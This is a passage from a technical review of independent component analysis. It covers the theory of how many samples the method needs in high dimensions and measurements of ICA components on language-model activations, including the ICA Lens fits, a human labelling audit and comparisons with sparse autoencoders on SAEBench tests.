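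In these simulations, every mixture was linear, none had more sources than inputs, and the mixing matrix almost always stayed fixed during learning. An experiment could relax these conditions and still use known sources, and it would be a better guide to how the rules might perform on language models than another mixture of four images. For example, a researcher could generate 2,000 artificial features, each active on about 1% of samples, add them along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and count how many a local rule recovers. Making some features occur together, or changing their frequencies halfway through, would also test the assumptions that sources are independent and that their statistics stay constant.

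## Theory of how many samples high-dimensional ICA needs

Several theoretical papers derive how fast the number of samples ICA needs grows with the data dimension d, mostly for a single neuron learning a single source. In these results, the neuron uses nearly all its samples to move from a random starting direction to one that overlaps noticeably with the source's direction.

### Finding a first trace of the source

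Suppose white data contain a source along the unit vector v, and a neuron starts with a random weight vector w of length 1. The overlap between w and v is α = w·v, which is 1 if the neuron's output contains only that source and 0 if it contains none of it. The squares of the d coordinates of w add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so α² is 1/d on average. The typical size of the overlap is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.036 when d = 768.

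At such a small overlap, the learning signal is very weak. If all the other directions are Gaussian, the output has excess kurtosis κα⁴, where κ is the excess kurtosis of the source. For a Laplace source in 768 dimensions, this is 3/768², or about 0.000005. A gradient method follows the slope of this function, which is proportional to κα³ and thus about 21,000 times smaller at α = 0.036 than at α = 1. Every sample also adds noise in all d directions. Learning speeds up as the overlap grows, because doubling the overlap makes the slope eight times as large.

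Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, call the slow initial period the search phase. It ends when the overlap reaches a fixed value that does not shrink as d grows. A fast descent phase follows. They consider problems in which the average loss depends only on α, and define the information exponent as the lowest power of α in that loss near α = 0, leaving out the constant. This exponent determines how many samples online gradient descent needs, up to logarithmic factors:

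| Information exponent | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | d |
| 3 | d² |
| 4 | d³ |

These numbers of samples are sufficient and also necessary, since with far fewer the overlap stays close to zero. The descent phase takes only about d samples in every case, compared with roughly d³ for the search when the exponent is 4.

### One non-Gaussian direction in Gaussian noise

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, apply this theory to ICA. Their data have the form

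x = S(√β νv + z)

where z is Gaussian noise, ν is 1 or −1 with equal chance, β sets the strength of the source and S is the whitening matrix. Before whitening, the variance along v is 1 + β, so PCA could find this direction. Whitening reduces it to 1, the same as in every other direction.

As usual in ICA, the loss is the average of a contrast function G(w·x). Ricci and colleagues expand it in powers of α. Each power's coefficient is the product of two factors, which measure the source's departure from a Gaussian and the sensitivity of G at that order. The first power drops out because the source has mean zero, the second because whitening has fixed the variance, and the third because the source is symmetric. The fourth is the lowest power that remains, so the information exponent is 4. The same reasoning applies to any symmetric source with non-zero excess kurtosis and to the usual contrast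 functions.

*Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Auddy and Yuan, 2023) shows that for d-dimensional data, order d samples contain enough information to recover the sources. However, algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, a standard proxy for efficient algorithms, need about d² samples, so d² is the benchmark for any practical method.

Ricci and colleagues prove that FastICA's first step from a random start needs order d⁴ samples to recover the direction v. The update averages xg(y), where y = w·x and g is the derivative of the contrast function G, and then subtracts a multiple of w. The subtraction removes the old direction and leaves a signal along v with a length of order α³, where α is the overlap between w and v. At a random start, α is about 1/√d, so this length is of order d^(−3/2). With n samples, each of the d coordinates has an error of order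 1/√n, so the error vector has a length of about √(d/n). This is shorter than the signal only if n is larger than d⁴.

The theorem covers one step, but simulations with several steps were consistent with it. In 50 dimensions, FastICA made no progress with batches of d² = 2,500 samples and found the direction within a few steps with batches of d⁴ = 6.25 million. With about 270,000 samples, it improved slowly and erratically. Reusing one batch instead of drawing a new one for each step did not change these conclusions.

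Plain online gradient descent does better because it keeps w and adds a small correction after each sample. Small gains can therefore accumulate, and each gain strengthens the signal for the next correction. Since the information exponent is 4, the method needs on the order of d³ samples.

Gradient descent can succeed with about d² samples if it uses a smoothed loss. Smoothing replaces the loss at w by its average over the directions w + λz, rescaled to length 1, where z is now a random unit vector at right angles to w. The ordinary loss is almost flat near α = 0, but this average also includes directions where it is less flat. The best λ is about d^(1/4). The contrast function must also match the data, so its lowest order here must be 4. An example is y⁴ − 6y² + 3, whose average on white data is the excess kurtosis. The common choices log cosh y and −exp(−y²/2) start at order 2, and smoothing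 them still leaves the requirement at about d³ samples. Ricci and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot tune the contrast to unknown data, although kurtosis is a natural first choice for symmetric sources.

### The one-neuron Hebbian rule

These results bear directly on local learning because the gradient of G(w·x) for one sample is g(y)x. Each entry, g(y)xⱼ, is a Hebbian product of a connection's input and a function of the neuron's output. If the neuron takes a step η along this gradient and then rescales w to length 1, the change is, to first order in η,

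Δwⱼ = ηg(y)(xⱼ − ywⱼ)

This is Oja's rule with the first y replaced by g(y). With g(y) = y³, it is a local rule that increases kurtosis, like Hyvärinen and Oja's rule. For a source of negative kurtosis, the sign of g changes, and the neuron needs another way to control the length of w. *The Scaling Limit of High-Dimensional Online Independent Component Analysis* (Wang and Lu, 2017) also describes this kind of update as gradient descent with rescaling. A single nonlinear Hebbian neuron therefore needs on the order of d³ samples on the data model of Ricci and colleagues.

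Rattray had already obtained the same power of d for a Hebbian rule in *Stochastic Trapping in a Solvable Model of On-line Independent Component Analysis*, by treating early learning as diffusion out of a trap. He found that the step size must be of order d⁻² for the neuron to escape, which then takes order d³ samples. Larger steps slow the escape. If η = ν/d² and g(y) = y³, the escape time contains the factor exp(0.94ν/|κ|), which is about 12,000 when ν is ten times |κ|.

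An equation derived by Wang and Lu shows where the step size comes from. Let q = α², let τ = ηd, and measure time t in units of d samples. For the cubic rule, with its sign matched to the source, q initially changes at the rate

dq/dt = 2τ|κ|q² − 15τ²q

The first term is the signal and the second is the effect of noise. The overlap grows only if q is greater than 15τ/(2|κ|). For any fixed τ, if a neuron's overlap starts too close to zero, it falls back to zero. With a random start, where q is about 1/d, growth requires η to be below 2|κ|/(15d²), which agrees with Rattray's d⁻² scaling.

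Gültekin, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Learning Rate Should Scale Inversely with High-Order Data Moments*, calculated such thresholds from the full equation. For a uniform source and τ = 0.02, the neuron must start with an overlap of at least 0.38, about ten times what a random start gives in 768 dimensions. They conclude that higher moments make learning less stable, but their sources all have fourth moments between 1 and about 2.25. These are below the Gaussian value of 3, so the sources with higher moments are closer to Gaussian. The results therefore support smaller steps for nearly Gaussian sources, not for heavy-tailed ones.

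A neuron might also be able to compute the smoothed update, although Ricci and colleagues present smoothing as an optimisation method. The effect of averaging over the random vector z depends only on the output y and the length of x, so the smoothed gradient is x multiplied by a function of y and |x|². Each connection would need only one global signal, |x|², beyond what the plain rule uses.

### Strongly non-Gaussian data

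The powers of d leave out the strength of the source, which can matter as much as the dimension. If the step size is half the threshold above, solving the equation for q gives a search phase of about 10d³/κ² samples:

| Source | Excess kurtosis | Samples for d = 768 | Samples for d = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.2 | 3.3 billion | 88 billion |
| Laplace | 3 | 520 million | 14 billion |
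| Active on 1% of samples, equally often positive and negative | 97 | 500,000 | 14 million |

These figures are rough because the equation ignores random fluctuations, which Rattray shows are as large as the signal near the start. They also cover only the search phase. In 768 dimensions, a neuron using the same step size for the sparse source would level off at an overlap of about 0.86, because large values of the source keep disturbing the weights, and it would need a smaller step size to get closer. Even so, the table shows how a strongly non-Gaussian source can offset the effect of a high dimension. The number of samples still grows as the cube of the dimension, but the multiplier falls with the square of the kurtosis.

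A proved bound is less favourable to sparse sources. Li and Jordan (2020), in *Stochastic Approximation for Online Tensorial Independent Component Analysis*, show that a number of samples proportional to B⁸/κ² is sufficient, where B measures how heavy the tails are. The sparse source in the table has a much larger κ than a source that is always 1 or −1, but its B is also much larger, so its bound is about three times as high. The bound may be loose, since it gives a sufficient number of samples rather than a necessary one.

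Ricci and colleagues tested FastICA on patches of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. With n = 2d patches, it was stuck in the search phase. With n = 2d², it made progress from the start, although in theory it needs on the order of d⁴. They considered three explanations for this discrepancy.

The first was skewness, which would lower the information exponent to 3. But FastICA's symmetric contrast functions cannot detect skewness. In a test of this, FastICA did not find a source that equals 0 half of the time, −1 a third of the time and 2 otherwise, which is skewed but has zero excess kurtosis. The second was that image sources have roughly Laplace distributions. With simulated Laplace sources, the number of samples needed still scaled as d⁴, though with larger fluctuations that might help in finite dimensions.

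The third explanation, which they favour, is that images are very strongly non-Gaussian along some directions. They measured the fourth moment of image patches along edge-like filters and divided it by the fourth moment along random directions. The ratio tended towards a number above 2, the value for a Laplace source in their model. But the estimates converged slowly, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

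A Hebbian rule can use skewness, which FastICA's usual contrasts cannot. Basalyga and Rattray, in *Statistical Dynamics of On-line Independent Component Analysis*, show that with g(y) = y² and a skewed source, the search takes order d² samples instead of d³, and the step size can be of order d^(−3/2). This could matter for language models because a feature that is either absent or positive is strongly skewed. If it is active on 1% of tokens with a fixed strength, its skewness is about 9.8. The cubic rule would not use this skewness to reduce the number of samples needed.

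### Several sources and several neurons

In the usual ICA model, all d sources are non-Gaussian, and a random starting direction can converge to any of them. In 768 dimensions, its overlap with the nearest source is typically about 0.12, compared with 0.036 for any given source. Li and Jordan analyse a single neuron with the cubic rule in this model, assuming that the sources have equal kurtosis. They prove that the neuron is equally likely to converge to each source. Their guarantee for a random start applies from order d³ samples, with steps of order d⁻², but its error bound becomes small only when the number of samples T is well above d⁴. A second phase with smaller steps then reduces the error to about √(d/T).

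Basalyga and Rattray analyse several neurons learning a small number of sources in Gaussian noise. The neurons learn the sources one at a time, and if the sources are symmetric, each requires a new search of order d³. If there are as many neurons as sources, and all the sources have the same kurtosis, the first search is short because any neuron can find any source. Later searches take longer because fewer free neurons and unlearned sources remain. With ten sources, the last search takes about 100 times as long as the first. If the kurtoses differ, the neurons tend to find the source with the largest kurtosis first.

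*Learnability and Competition in High-Dimensional Multi-Component ICA* (Genç, Demir and Doğan, 2026) derives exact equations for neurons that learn together. For two sources whose kurtoses have the same sign, the first neuron learns the source with the larger |κ|α², where κ is the source's kurtosis and α is its initial overlap with the neuron. The neuron therefore learns a source with kurtosis 97 rather than a Laplace source, unless its initial overlap with the Laplace source is more than 5.7 times as large. When two neurons start to learn the same source, one has to move away from it and start again, which slows learning and requires a smaller step size. With ten sources, raising the step size makes the neurons fail to recover one source after another, so a step size that works for some sources can be too large for others.

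Neither analysis covers a fully local network. Basalyga and Rattray's rule contains a non-local term that keeps the weight vectors at right angles, while Genç and colleagues use the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which corrects each weight vector using the earlier ones. Their equations also describe overlaps that are already substantial, such as 0.3, and leave out the search phase.

No comparable theorem appears to exist for the error-gated rule, the similarity-matching networks or Predictive Entropy Maximization. The d³ result does not automatically apply to these methods, because their neurons influence one another through global signals or lateral connections. In the error-gated rule, the noise in the shared factor grows with the number of outputs, which could increase the number of samples it needs.

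The network based on fourth-order blind identification may need fewer samples. The batch method computes the eigenvectors of ⟨|h|²hhᵀ⟩, where h is a whitened sample. A single source in Gaussian noise raises one eigenvalue by κ. If whitening makes the sample covariance exactly the identity, the random error in this matrix is of order d/√n, which is smaller than κ once n exceeds about d²/κ². So the batch method should need only order d² samples. With many sources, the gaps between their kurtoses replace κ, so sources with similar kurtoses take more samples to separate. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) gives the batch method's limiting error as the sample grows, when the fourth moments are distinct. It does not show how many samples the online network needs while it is still learning its whitening and rotation.

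### The scaling at the width of a language model

The residual streams of two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, have 768 and 2,304 dimensions. The powers of d are then:

| Requirement | Applies to | d = 768 | d = 2,304 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d² | Gradient descent with a matched, smoothed loss | 590,000 | 5.3 million |
| d³ | Plain online gradient descent, including the one-neuron Hebbian rule | 450 million | 12 billion |
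| d⁴ | FastICA | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 × 10¹³ |

ICA Lens, a method for analysing language models, uses one million activations, which is more than d² for the smaller width and less than d² for the larger. We can't tell from this comparison whether a million is enough, because the table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and the kurtosis calculation shows that a constant can change the number of samples needed by a factor of a thousand.

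The data model is also a hard case, because whitening leaves only the shape of one distribution to learn from. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) proves the same d³ requirement for a different kind of input that also has no useful correlations. Other information can reduce the number of samples needed. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) considers data with one direction that stands out by its variance and another that is visible only in higher-order averages. Learning the second takes at least d³ samples if the variables behind the two directions are uncorrelated, but the requirement changes if they are correlated. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026), dependence between hidden variables allows simple networks to find a direction that would otherwise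 be hard to find. Correlated features, which violate the assumptions of ICA, might therefore be easier to find in a language model than independent ones.

Other differences could make ICA harder on activations. The theorems assume independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in a text share a topic and a language, so a million tokens may carry much less information than a million independent samples. The theorems also assume a fixed mixing matrix and no more sources than dimensions.

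A local rule doesn't have to start from random weights. In Li and Jordan's analysis, a neuron that starts within 30 degrees of a source needs only order d samples to refine its direction, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the source. A batch method could supply such a start. With order d² samples, Auddy and Yuan's initialisation gives FastICA starting directions that usefully overlap with the sources. The local rule would then only have to refine these directions and follow them if they changed, so it would skip the part of learning that needs the most samples.

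## Measurements of ICA on language-model activations

The earliest work of this kind applied ICA to word embeddings. These are simpler than activations because each word in the vocabulary has the same vector in every sentence.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found that a word's largest components, taken together, often describe it sensibly. "Ferrari" scores high on one component whose top words concern cars and on another whose top words are Italian. They also fitted ICA separately to embeddings for seven languages, with 50,000 words in each, and then matched the components. Many components, such as those for first names, ships and plants, had clear counterparts in every language. PCA components matched much less well. ICA components also matched between word embeddings and 100,000 token vectors from BERT, an early transformer,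 so they are unlikely to be artifacts of a single fit.

*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) measured the readability of components with a word intruder test. A person sees the four words with the most extreme values on a component, mixed with one intruder, and has to pick the intruder. People found it 42% of the time for ICA components and 31% of the time for the original coordinates, while guessing would give 20%. The highest achievable score was only about 50%, because the test covered both ends of each component and usually only one end has a meaning. About 160 of the 512 components had no clear direction, and Musil and Mareček suspect that these mostly contain noise.

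ICA can also give different components when it starts from different random weights. In *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) ran ICA ten times on the same data and grouped similar components into 300 clusters. Only 118 clusters passed their threshold for reproducibility in English, 104 in Chinese and 64 in Japanese. They also tried BERT activations, but ICA did not converge, which they attributed mainly to a lack of data.

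In *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, Musil and Mareček (2024) applied ICA to activations from Llama 3, a large language model. They gave the model one short prompt for each of 250,000 words and recorded one activation vector per word from layer 8. They used PCA to reduce these vectors from 4,096 or 8,192 dimensions to 512 or 1,024, then ran FastICA. They then used GPT-4o to name the components. In one fit, more than 20 components stood for particular languages and more than 40 related to computer code. The names are plausible, but the study has no interpretability score or baseline, and activations for isolated words can't show how a component behaves in running text.

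### ICA as a baseline for sparse autoencoders

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used ICA as one of several baselines. They worked mainly with two small Pythia models, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. To score each feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from passages in which it was active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

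Averaged over 150 features, SAEs scored well above ICA on interpretability in the early layers, but the gap shrank with depth. ICA was comparable in layer 4, and in the final layer SAEs hardly improved on the baselines. ICA also did better than random directions, the original coordinates and PCA. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that interference from other features is roughly Gaussian, so real features stand out by their heavy tails. Their data gave this some support, but kurtosis correlated only weakly with interpretability score (about 0.2).

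In the 2023 comparison, ICA converged so slowly that the researchers fitted it to only about 4 million activations, whereas they trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million. Liu and Han (2026) argue in *ICA Lens* that studies like this one underestimated ICA because they used an unoptimised FastICA program that handles language-model activations poorly. Too little data seems a less likely cause, since Liu and Han used only 1 million activations per layer, and for wider models. But they did not rerun the 2023 comparison with their improved method, so it is still unclear how much the program mattered.

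### Fitting ICA to a million activations

Liu and Han fitted ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, and to the models' fixed token embeddings. For each layer, they sampled one million residual-stream activations at random positions in a general text collection, with up to 1,024 tokens of context. They chose ICA partly because it takes fewer resources than training SAEs. The public SAEs for Gemma 2, called Gemma Scope, each took 4 to 16 billion tokens to train, at least 4,000 times as much data.

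The procedure differs from the standard one in three ways. The first is row normalisation, which divides each activation vector by its length before whitening. Without this step, the few tokens with extremely large activations can dominate the fit.

Normalisation has a side effect on the ICA model. If x = As, then

x/|x| = A(s/|x|)

Dividing each activation x by its length |x| keeps the directions in A the same but multiplies all the strengths by 1/|x|. When one source is strong, x is longer and every other strength shrinks, so sources that were independent become somewhat dependent. In practice the gain in stability seems to outweigh this. A local network could normalise its inputs easily, since it needs only one number per token.

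The second change relaxes the test for convergence. FastICA normally stops only when every component's direction has almost stopped changing between iterations. In a fit with hundreds of components, a few that keep oscillating can make the whole layer fail. Liu and Han accept a layer that fails this strict test if 95% of its components have settled, and they flag the other components as unstable. The table gives their results for GPT-2 Small.

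| Activations | Convergence test | Layers accepted | Total iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Strict | 2 of 12 | 3,492 |
| Raw | Relaxed if strict fails | 6 of 12 | 2,954 |
| Normalised | Strict | 8 of 12 | 3,107 |
| Normalised | Relaxed if strict fails | 10 of 12 | 2,741 |

The best setting still needed an average of 228 iterations per layer, each over the full million activations. That is far more than the five to ten that Hyvärinen and Oja described in 1996 as usual.

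Convergence also doesn't show that the components are correct. With only 1,000 normalised activations, nine layers passed the strict test, one more than with a million. But 1,000 samples are far too few to reliably estimate the 294,528 angles of a rotation in 768 dimensions. A better check would be to repeat each fit from different random weights, as Li and colleagues did for embeddings, but Liu and Han report no such test. SAEs have the same weakness, since only about 30% of their features recur when training starts from a different random seed, according to a finding cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026).

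Third, if a layer still fails, Liu and Han keep halving the number of components until it passes or only 16 remain. In standard FastICA, a fit with fewer components than dimensions keeps only the directions of largest variance, so anything the model stores in the others is lost. This probably happened often in Gemma. Its residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, but of the 47 residual-stream components that the researchers later sampled at random, none is numbered above 890. Most of its layers therefore seem to have ended up with 1,152 components or fewer.

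### Kurtosis and context length

For each layer, Liu and Han compared the excess kurtosis of the ICA components with that of 32,768 random directions and of the decoder directions of public SAEs. Random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions had clearly higher kurtosis, and ICA components had the highest.

ICA's lead over random directions is expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions and would find some even in Gaussian noise. If a direction points at one of n white samples in d dimensions, that sample's projection is about √d. This adds about d² to the sum of fourth powers and raises the excess kurtosis by about d²/n. With a million samples, the increase is about 0.6 for GPT-2 Small and 5.3 for Gemma. ICA fitted to Gaussian data of the same size would be a stricter baseline.

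Most of the components meet even this standard. In random samples of 50 components per model, the median excess kurtosis is about 24 for GPT-2 Small, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen. These values lie between those of the Laplace source (3) and the very sparse source (97) used as examples in earlier sections. At an excess kurtosis κ of 20, a single Hebbian neuron's search phase would need an estimated 10d³/κ² samples, where d is the activation width. This is about 11 million activations for GPT-2 Small and about 306 million for Gemma.

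Such high kurtosis may also explain why FastICA works here with far fewer than the d⁴ samples needed in theory for a weakly non-Gaussian direction. Ricci and colleagues suspected the same explanation for image patches.

The result for SAEs is more informative than the one for ICA, because SAE training does not directly reward kurtosis. It suggests that directions useful for sparse reconstruction also tend to be non-Gaussian. But it doesn't show that SAE features are less selective than ICA components. Liu and Han projected activations onto the SAEs' decoder directions, whereas an SAE computes its features with its encoder, which sets most of them to zero. The features could have much heavier tails than those projections.

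Liu and Han next asked how much text a component depends on. They took the passages in which a component responded most strongly, typically about 20, and fed the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to the last 11. The component's effective receptive field is the average number of tokens needed for the component to rank among the 15 strongest again, with its original sign.

Components that depend only on the current token dominate the early layers. Later layers contain more components that depend on longer passages, and the components with the longest contexts are often most common in the middle layers. Components with higher kurtosis tend to depend on shorter contexts, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. For example, a component that responds to the word "after" is inactive on nearly all tokens and very active on a few, which gives it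 an excess kurtosis of 298. A component for geopolitical conflict has a kurtosis of only 7.8.

A drawback of using ICA to monitor a model is that the most non-Gaussian directions are often the least informative, because they track features anyone can see by reading the text, such as the word "after". Components that track a topic, a plan or a relation between distant sentences are closer to Gaussian, so by the same formula a Hebbian neuron would need more samples to find them.

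### The audit of 150 components

To test whether people can interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 converged ones at random from each model. For each component, an expert annotator read the texts with the highest scores, proposed a label, and then wrote new sentences that should or should not activate it. In GPT-2 Small, a component labelled "After" scored −22.4 on that word in a sentence about playing outside after homework. Replacing "after" with "when" changed the score to −1.0. The sign of the scores is arbitrary. A component for gaming language scored 21.5 in advice about when to fight a dragon, and 0.2 at the same point in a similar sentence about dinner.

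| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. The most common kinds were single words (54) and short phrases (33). Another 11 reflected the form of a word, such as its first letter, and 20 reflected sentence structure or topic. The remaining 25 included broad topics, positions in a document and long-range patterns. For example, one component in Gemma responds when a text refers back to one of two alternatives it has just introduced.

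In the published list, low kurtosis is also a useful warning sign that a component may be hard to label. Ten of the 150 components have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. The annotators found no clear label for six of these, gave three a low-confidence label, and gave one a high-confidence label.

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new test sentences. The expert judged 121 supported and six partly supported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8 out of 10. Many of the revised labels were narrower. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" was changed to refer to the full stop that ends a title in a reference list.

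This careful work makes it hard to dismiss the components as meaningless. But the second check was not blind, because the expert saw the first label and its evidence before writing the test sentences. The check also included no deliberately wrong labels, so it doesn't show whether the expert would have rejected one. The test sentences mostly concern strong responses, so they don't show how well a label predicts a component's moderate values. The automated score of Cunningham and colleagues would be a stricter test of those.

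Sampling only converged components probably made little difference, because the relaxed rule allows at most 5% of a layer's components to be unstable. The fits with reduced component counts are a bigger limitation, because the audit did not cover the directions those fits discarded.

Most importantly, the audit had no control group. Liu and Han used random directions for the kurtosis comparison, but the annotators did not label any of them, and nobody fitted ICA to a model with random weights. So we don't know how many labels the same annotators would have found for random directions, or for ICA directions in an untrained model.

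### What random models and random dictionaries can explain

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control of this kind for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both versions and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test descriptions of 100 features per SAE.

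Training made a clearer difference to the scores in the smallest models than in the largest, where the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector for each token, so that the same word never had the same embedding twice, and scores fell almost to chance.

A likely reason is that a random transformer still receives text. Each occurrence of "after" has the same embedding, and random layers can pass this information on. An SAE can then find a feature for "after", and a description of that feature will predict its activity well. The description would be correct, but it would be about the input rather than anything the model had learned to compute.

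The same could be true of many ICA components. Of the 150 in the audit, 65 are labelled as single words or word forms, and a randomly weighted GPT-2 might well yield similar ones. Heap and colleagues also found that features became less tied to particular tokens in the later layers of trained models, but remained token-specific in random models. The ICA components of trained models similarly shift towards longer contexts in later layers. The 45 components for sentence structure, topics and broader patterns are therefore better evidence of learned structure than the 65 for words and forms. It would be easy to test this by fitting ICA to a randomly weighted copy of each model and comparing the receptive fields.

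Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while fixing either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or while keeping each decoder direction close to a random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
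|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This restriction is weaker than it may sound, because it still lets a direction reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the start, far more than chance in 2,304 dimensions. Even so, the small differences show that these tests do not reliably distinguish a good dictionary from a mediocre one. ICA could therefore match SAEs on such a test without finding equally good features.

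### Sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation

Liu and Han compared ICA with SAEs on two tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. They used two layers from each model.

Sparse probing measures how much information a few features contain about a concept, such as whether a news article belongs to the category "World". The test averages each feature over the tokens of each article and picks the k features whose averages differ most between articles inside and outside the category. It then trains a linear classifier, called a probe, on only those k features and measures the probe's accuracy on new articles. An ICA component can be positive or negative, so Liu and Han split each one into two nonnegative features.

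Averaged over eight datasets, ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, another dictionary method that needs little training. On one Gemma layer, it also beat smaller Matryoshka SAEs, whose dictionaries still work when cut short. Dictionary size alone therefore does not explain the result. Liu and Han plot these results against k but don't give a table of scores.

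Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether an edit can remove one concept without disturbing others. It starts with a probe for each category. For a category such as "World", it sets the N most relevant features to zero, rebuilds the activation and measures how much each probe's performance drops. The score is high if the "World" probe gets much worse and the other probes hardly change.

ICA scored higher than public SAEs when N was small or medium. At larger N, the SAEs matched ICA and sometimes scored higher. The project page for *ICA Lens* notes that ICA's unintended effects rise at N = 500. ICA on GPT-2 Small gives at most 768 components, or 1,536 one-sided features, so removing 500 removes about a third of them, compared with about 3% of an SAE with 16,000 features. The small size of the ICA basis may also help it at low N, because a large dictionary often splits a concept among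 several features, and removing only a few leaves part of the concept in place.

Chanin gives a reason to discount the TPP result in particular. He trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features, so he could measure how well each SAE recovered them. He then checked whether the benchmark scores agreed with those measurements.

| Test | Correlation with true recovery of features |
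|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.70 |
| Sparse probing, k = 4 | 0.76 |
| Sparse probing, k = 16 | 0.49 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP, N = 100 | 0.46 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.60 |

TPP was useless at N = 10. At larger N, it tracked recovery more closely when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to learn, which suggests that it measures something other than recovery. In language models, TPP scores with N of 50 or more fell as SAE training went on, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse. The scores were also noisy. At N = 50, one SAE's average score was 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin advises against using TPP. Liu and Han cite his audit and say that TPP should not be read in isolation.

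So ICA's clearest advantage over SAEs comes from the less trustworthy test, at the small values of N where that test is least reliable. The sparse probing result is more credible, but that test could give similar scores to methods of different quality. Chanin found that nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single features at k = 16, including some that were much worse than others at recovering the true directions. Liu and Han also did not run either test on random directions, so the margin over a random basis is unknown.

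Both tests evaluate features using probes that researchers trained for the purpose, so neither measures whether the language model itself uses the directions. A direction could carry information about news categories that the model never uses when it predicts the next word. Researchers could check this by changing a component and seeing whether the model's output changes in the way the component's label implies. Liu and Han leave such steering experiments to future work.

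### Overlap with sparse autoencoder features

If ICA and SAEs find the same directions by different methods, that would be some evidence that the directions are real. So for each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the public SAE decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring sign. Most components matched moderately well, and the similarity changed little across layers. They then picked the audited components with the lowest, median and highest similarity in each model and checked whether the matching SAE feature was active at the token where the ICA component peaked.

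| Position in each model's sample | Cosine similarity | Was the SAE feature active? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 to 0.10 | No, in all three models |
| Median | 0.42 to 0.44 | Yes, in all three |
| Highest | 0.68 to 0.75 | Yes, in all three |

Some similarity would arise by chance, because each component has thousands of SAE directions to match. A random direction in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.15 with the nearest of 30,000 other random directions. In 2,304 dimensions with 16,000 candidates, it is about 0.09. The lowest matches are no better than chance, while the median ones are far above it. But even a similarity of 0.43 means the two directions are about 65 degrees apart, so the typical ICA component is related to an SAE feature but not identical to it.

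In a passage about a visit to a bank, the strongest SAE features mostly peaked at a single token or a short span, while several ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The brief SAE peaks are consistent with SAE training, which penalizes activity. This pattern suggests that ICA components may represent the context of a passage and SAE features particular events in it.

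Comparing ICA components with SAE features can expose poor labels. The SAE feature closest to Gemma's ICA component for female-centred narrative had a public label about affirmation and encouragement. When the researchers tested the feature, it scored 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's interests, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and 41 on one about a man who likes cars and football. The ICA component's label seems to describe the feature more accurately.

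Moderate overlap has several possible explanations. ICA might find real features that the SAEs missed, or it might merge features that the SAEs separate correctly, as it would have to under superposition. A synthetic benchmark with known features, like the one Chanin used, could help distinguish between these, but Liu and Han did not test ICA on one. In one such test by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained 71% of the variance.

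### Batch fits and local rules

All these fits to language-model activations used batch FastICA rather than a local online rule, so they give only indirect evidence about local rules. They suggest that activations contain strongly non-Gaussian directions that people can often label. A local rule that reached the same solution would find the same directions, but these fits don't show that a local rule would reach it. FastICA averaged over a million stored activations at each of hundreds of steps, and it still failed to converge at full size on two layers of GPT-2 Small.

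Liu and Han have published their fitted components, so someone could run the error-gated rule or a similarity-matching network on the same normalised activations and count how many of those components it recovers and how many samples it needs. A close match would be the first evidence that a local rule can find much the same components as FastICA in a language model's activations, but a mismatch would not prove the local rule wrong, because the published components are not known to be the true sources.

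## Evidence on whether activations fit the independent-source model

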